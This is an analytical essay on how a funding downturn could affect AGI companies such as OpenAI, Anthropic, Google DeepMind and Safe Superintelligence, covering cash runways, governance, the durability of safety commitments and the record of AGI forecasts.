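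Funding for AGI companies looks less secure. In late November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). AI share prices have also fallen, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, already writes of a "broad downturn" for the industry. But investors put more than $117 billion into Anthropic in November, so funding has not dried up. If it did, AGI companies might run short of money while their research was still going well.

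### What people expect to happen

A downturn could make AGI companies change their goal, because their founders' beliefs matter only while someone pays for the work. Vicarious set out to build human-level AI and ended up making software for industrial robots. Some people who worry about AI risk think a downturn would only delay AGI, perhaps from 2030 to 2040, because OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build AGI rather than chatbots and would keep that aim.

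Others expect investors to insist on products. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. In *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, Landymore (2026) recalls that Sam Altman had once said he would do so only as a last resort. The decision shows that OpenAI wants revenue, but the company may still be pursuing AGI, since Google's advertisements have paid for DeepMind's research for more than a decade.

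A better test is the share of a company's computing power that goes to research rather than serving customers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which $5 billion went to research and development. If that share fell well below half and stayed there, OpenAI would look much more like a product company. The test is imperfect because some research only prepares the next product.

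Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American companies would shrink, raise their prices and look for defence contracts. It argues that China would cope better, because its AI companies draw on state money as well as private capital and concentrate on cheap, practical models. The essay attributes a possible crash partly to models reaching a plateau. METR's results contradict this, but investors could lose patience for other reasons.

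Defence contracts would have to be far larger to replace private money. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of cash burn, $200 million lasts less than two days. Military work can also conflict with a company's safety rules. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company that badly needed the contract would have found it harder to refuse.

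If one American company failed, its rivals could hire its researchers and buy its models, so AGI research might continue even if several companies failed. A government might also rescue a company for fear of falling behind China, much as fear of Japan led the United States to spend more on AI in the 1980s.

### What the companies have and what they owe

Safe Superintelligence, the fourth company in the table, is much smaller than the others. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

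| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion | $127.6 billion | None known |
| Cash flow | About −$45 billion expected in 2026 | +$3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 | −$9.1 billion in the third quarter | Not public |
| Recent fundraising | Seeking $20 billion | $117.6 billion in November 2026 | $41.1 billion in the third quarter | About $3 billion by 2025 |
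| Future spending | $856 billion planned on computing | $630 billion of computing contracts | $924 billion of purchase commitments of all kinds | Not public |
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary company | Private company |

OpenAI depends most on new money. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). It expects to burn about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had forecast (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). In February it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

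Investors have become warier. OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion, and had not closed the round by early December. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, adds that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. The $20 billion would cover a little over five months of cash burn at the 2026 rate.

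Anthropic is in a much stronger position. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its stock market listing (Tully, 2026). The listing brought in $91.6 billion, and a separate sale of shares to seven technology companies added $26 billion, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The total is about $240 billion. Its operations also brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

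Anthropic has signed seven computing contracts worth $630 billion. It can't cancel contracts making up 70% of that value, so it owes $441 billion, nearly twice its cash, whether or not it uses the computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total commitments at about $800 billion and the cash before the listing at $131 billion.

Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has by far the largest business, with operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But it spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other equipment that quarter, while its operations generated $42.3 billion of cash, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). It covered the gap by selling notes and new shares. If investors stopped buying them,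 Alphabet could close the gap without shutting DeepMind by cutting its equipment spending by about 18%.

A general slump would hurt Alphabet more than this suggests. It has guaranteed $98.5 billion of payments connected with other companies' data centres and power equipment, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet would have to pay if the data centres' tenants failed, which is most likely when its own AI business is also doing badly.

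The companies also depend on one another. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately. Microsoft also rents computers to Anthropic. If Anthropic cut its orders, a company like Microsoft could lose revenue while its investment fell in value, just when Anthropic might want it to invest again.

### How long the cash would last

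A company's runway is the time until it runs out of money if nobody outside gives it more:

runway in months = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly revenue).

If a company's revenue exceeds its spending, it can continue indefinitely. Otherwise, its runway depends heavily on the gap between spending and revenue. Because both are large, a modest fall in revenue can shorten the runway a great deal.

OpenAI does not publish its cash balance, so the example below assumes $60 billion. It expects to take in $105 billion in revenue and burn $40 billion in cash in 2027, which implies spending of about $145 billion. The same calculation for 2026 gives spending of about $80 billion.

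| What happens in 2027 | Revenue | Spending | Monthly shortfall | Runway with $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue triples, as forecast | $105 billion | $145 billion | $3.3 billion | 18 months |
| Revenue only doubles | $70 billion | $145 billion | $6.3 billion | 10 months |
| Revenue stays at the 2026 level | $35 billion | $145 billion | $9.2 billion | 7 months |
| Revenue stays flat and OpenAI freezes spending | $35 billion | $80 billion | $3.8 billion | 16 months |
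| Revenue falls 30% and OpenAI freezes spending | $24.5 billion | $80 billion | $4.6 billion | 13 months |
| Revenue stays flat and OpenAI cuts spending to $50 billion | $35 billion | $50 billion | $1.3 billion | 48 months |

The table shows that OpenAI could be in financial trouble even without losing customers. If its revenue only doubled, its runway would shrink from 18 months to 10. The middle rows are too pessimistic, because OpenAI would need fewer computers to serve fewer customers, so some of its costs would fall. The last row, on the other hand, assumes that suppliers would let OpenAI out of its contracts.

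Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month. Its adjusted operating margin was 11%, so it was spending about $5 billion a month. If revenue halved and costs stayed the same, the company would lose $2.2 billion a month, and $240 billion would last about nine years.

But Anthropic's costs will rise, because it has signed contracts for far more computing. Suppose the $441 billion falls due evenly over six years, which is $6.1 billion a month, and everything else costs $2 billion a month. With half of today's revenue, Anthropic would then lose $5.3 billion a month and run out of cash in just under four years. If it also had to pay for the contracts it can cancel, the money would last about two and a half years. These estimates depend heavily on the actual payment dates and on revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters, and if it doubled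 from today's level, Anthropic could easily afford the contracts.

If Safe Superintelligence still had $3 billion and spent $100 million a month, it could continue for 30 months, even if AI sales slumped. After that it would have no income from customers, like KMS Fusion when its private money ran out.

These runways don't predict when a company would close, because managers would cut spending long before the money ran out, and lenders might step in earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to fund some of their growth with debt. Shareholders who believe in AGI may accept years without a return, but lenders expect payment on time, and in a bankruptcy they could press for the sale of the company's most valuable assets.

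### Who could make them stop

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes this requirement for Anthropic, whose purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

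Neither purpose obliges the company to build AGI. Anthropic could argue that it was fulfilling its purpose by maintaining the models it already sells. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing and start helping if another project with similar values came close to building AGI first. The law that lets directors put the purpose ahead of profit would also let them stop pursuing AGI.

Voting control probably matters more. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders hold a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company indefinitely. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would take over once enough founders had left, but until then the founders and employees together can overrule it. Outside shareholders who wanted Anthropic to drop expensive research could not easily replace the management. They could sell their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise more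 money.

Anthropic's founders can ignore their shareholders, but they still have to honor $441 billion of contracts. Lenat had similar protection from shareholders at Cycorp, but he had few debts.

A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business. That protects the mission from a shareholder vote, but the company needs so much new money that investors can set conditions for the next funding round instead. Alphabet doesn't need outside money to keep DeepMind open, and its co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes, so DeepMind's future depends largely on them and on Alphabet's managers. Alphabet was patient with Waymo, but Ford and GM stopped funding the driverless-car companies they had backed, even though they had money too.

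### Where fusion is a poor guide

Fusion companies have never sold electricity, while OpenAI and Anthropic together took in nearly $27 billion in three months. Revenue helps an AGI company survive, but it also makes giving up on AGI easier. A fusion start-up that abandons fusion usually has little left to sell, whereas an AGI company could stop training larger models, dismiss many of its researchers and try to survive by selling its existing products.

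That retreat would work only if the company's rivals slowed down too. Customers can switch to a better model within days, so a company that stopped improving its models would soon lose the revenue it was trying to protect. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has told investors that it plans to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to keep going that no fusion laboratory had. For the same reason, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic was pursuing AGI or just trying to keep its customers.

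A technical stall could reverse that pressure. If the best models stopped improving, cheaper ones would catch up and prices would fall. The leading companies would then lose revenue just as investors began to doubt AGI, and they could well lose customers to the cheap Chinese models that Chatham House describes. A purely financial downturn, by contrast, would leave the leaders with better products than their competitors.

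AI chips also lose their value much sooner than fusion equipment. NIF finished its laser in 2009 and used it to set its energy record in 2025, while Alphabet writes off its servers over about six years. Alphabet's depreciation reached $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 49% more than a year earlier. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a new chip after six years does the same work for an eighth of the price. An AGI company therefore can't shut down its data centres and wait for better times, the way a fusion laboratory might store a magnet.

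However, a slump would make chips cheaper for any company that still had cash. If a weaker company defaulted on payments for its data centres, Anthropic or Alphabet might take them over at a discount. So a downturn could leave the field with less money but concentrate more computing power in one or two companies.

AI researchers can also change employers more easily than fusion physicists, whose work is often tied to one machine. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within days. In a downturn, staff with worthless share options could leave just as quickly. They would take much of their knowledge with them, so the company might fail while its research continued elsewhere.

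Finally, AI can improve on a smaller budget. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a company that lost half its computing power could train a model as good as its last one about eight months later. Similarly, NIF's researchers raised their yield with almost the same laser.

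AI researchers often need large experiments to discover more efficient methods, so a company that cut its budget might find fewer of them. But AI researchers with half as many chips can still run experiments every day, whereas fusion researchers who lost their one big machine had to wait for another.

### Which safety commitments would survive

Safety work would be vulnerable in a downturn, but some commitments would be much easier to drop than others.

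| Commitment | What it rests on | Could a company drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents | State law in California and, from January 2027, New York | Not while the law covers it |
| The safety thresholds in the framework | Mostly the company's choice | Yes, by publishing a new version |
| OpenAI's directors considering only the mission on safety questions | Its 2025 agreements with state attorneys general | Not without risking legal action |
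| Anthropic's evaluators working inside the company | An agreement with the evaluators | Probably, when the agreement ends |
| Safety researchers and the computing power they use | The company's choice | Yes |

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI's revenue would have to drop by almost 99% from its 2026 level to fall below that threshold. A company that lost that much revenue would probably close or be sold to a larger one that the law already covered.

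The revenue threshold is more likely to miss a company that never had revenue. Safe Superintelligence could spend billions of dollars on a very powerful model and still fall below it. A small company that hired a failed laboratory's researchers and bought its models could also fall below it, unless it belonged to a larger group. California's law, which New York's resembles, counts the previous calendar year's revenue, including that of affiliated companies, so a company whose sales suddenly collapsed would stay covered for the rest of that year.

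The law requires companies to publish frameworks but lets their managers decide most of what those frameworks say, and managers' record between 2024 and 2026 is not reassuring. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October OpenAI closed another team, which studied whether the world was ready for AGI, and in February 2026 it closed its Mission Alignment team. It moved many of their members to other teams, so these closures don't show how many safety researchers it lost.

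Published policies changed too. In February 2025 Google revised its principles to remove a promise not to build AI for weapons. Two months later OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping would do little good while others went ahead. It took the same position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

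These changes are evidence about the effects of competition rather than delay. The companies made them while money was plentiful and their models were improving fast, so they weren't reacting to a missed AGI date. A downturn might relieve some of the competitive pressure by removing rivals, but it might also make the survivors compete harder for the remaining customers.

Dismissing safety researchers would save very little. Employing 300 of them at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, less than half a percent of OpenAI's 2026 spending. Companies would be more tempted to shorten the testing of a new model. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, each extra month of testing would cost the company about $560 million in sales. A company with only seven months of cash might not accept that loss, though one with four years of cash could.

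Managers also have a reason to play down the danger when they need investors. Anthropic has warned about AI more often than most of its rivals, yet Mowshowitz found that its prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary business risks. He thinks the company was also playing down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Investors might well pay less for shares in a company that emphasised either point, so the prospectus may reflect the need to sell shares more than what Anthropic would do.

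### What the leaders have promised

AGI forecasts have moved both later and earlier, so some slip rates are negative. A rate of −1 means the predicted date moved one year earlier for every year that passed.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2011: about 2028 | 2023: an even chance by 2028 | 0 |
| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind | 2010: a twenty-year project | 2025: in five to ten years | 0–0.3 |
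| OpenAI's leaders | May 2023: conceivably within ten years | January 2025: probably by January 2029 | −2.6 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024: as early as 2026 | January 2026: in as little as one to two years | 0.8–1.6 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024: probably in 2025 | January 2026: by the end of 2026 | About 0.6 |

Legg's forecast is the most impressive because he published it when few researchers took AGI seriously and has hardly changed it since. Hassabis described the twenty-year plan in later interviews, so his starting date is less certain.

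In less than two years, OpenAI's leaders brought their date forward by more than four years. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues wrote that AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years. In January 2025, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term. The change may have been smaller than the dates suggest, because the first statement described a possibility and the second an expectation. Altman could at least point to better models, whereas the White House had no comparable progress to cite when it brought fusion's target forward.

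Amodei was giving the earliest plausible date for powerful AI, not the most likely one, although his rate looks as bad as fusion's. He wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he still allowed for a much longer wait. A forecast worded like that is almost impossible to prove wrong, but it can still mislead because people tend to remember the year and forget the qualification.

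The forecasters also have different systems in mind. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Legg forecasts a system that can do the intellectual tasks people typically can, which is a lower standard. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2025 Altman was saying that AGI was not a very useful term.

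OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft used another definition. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, a financial target more than a description of intelligence. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel makes it harder to redefine the goal under the contract, but OpenAI could still use the word however it liked in public.

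Investors may find claims about money easier to check than claims about progress towards AGI. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI reported annualised revenue (a year's sales estimated from a shorter period) of about $50 billion. That was almost $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore. The correction damaged confidence in the company, even though its sales were growing fast. No comparable figure exists for progress towards AGI, so an exaggeration about it could go uncorrected for years.

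Altman has set one goal that outsiders could judge more easily. In October 2025 he said OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI misses that date, it could announce a later one or call a less capable system a researcher.
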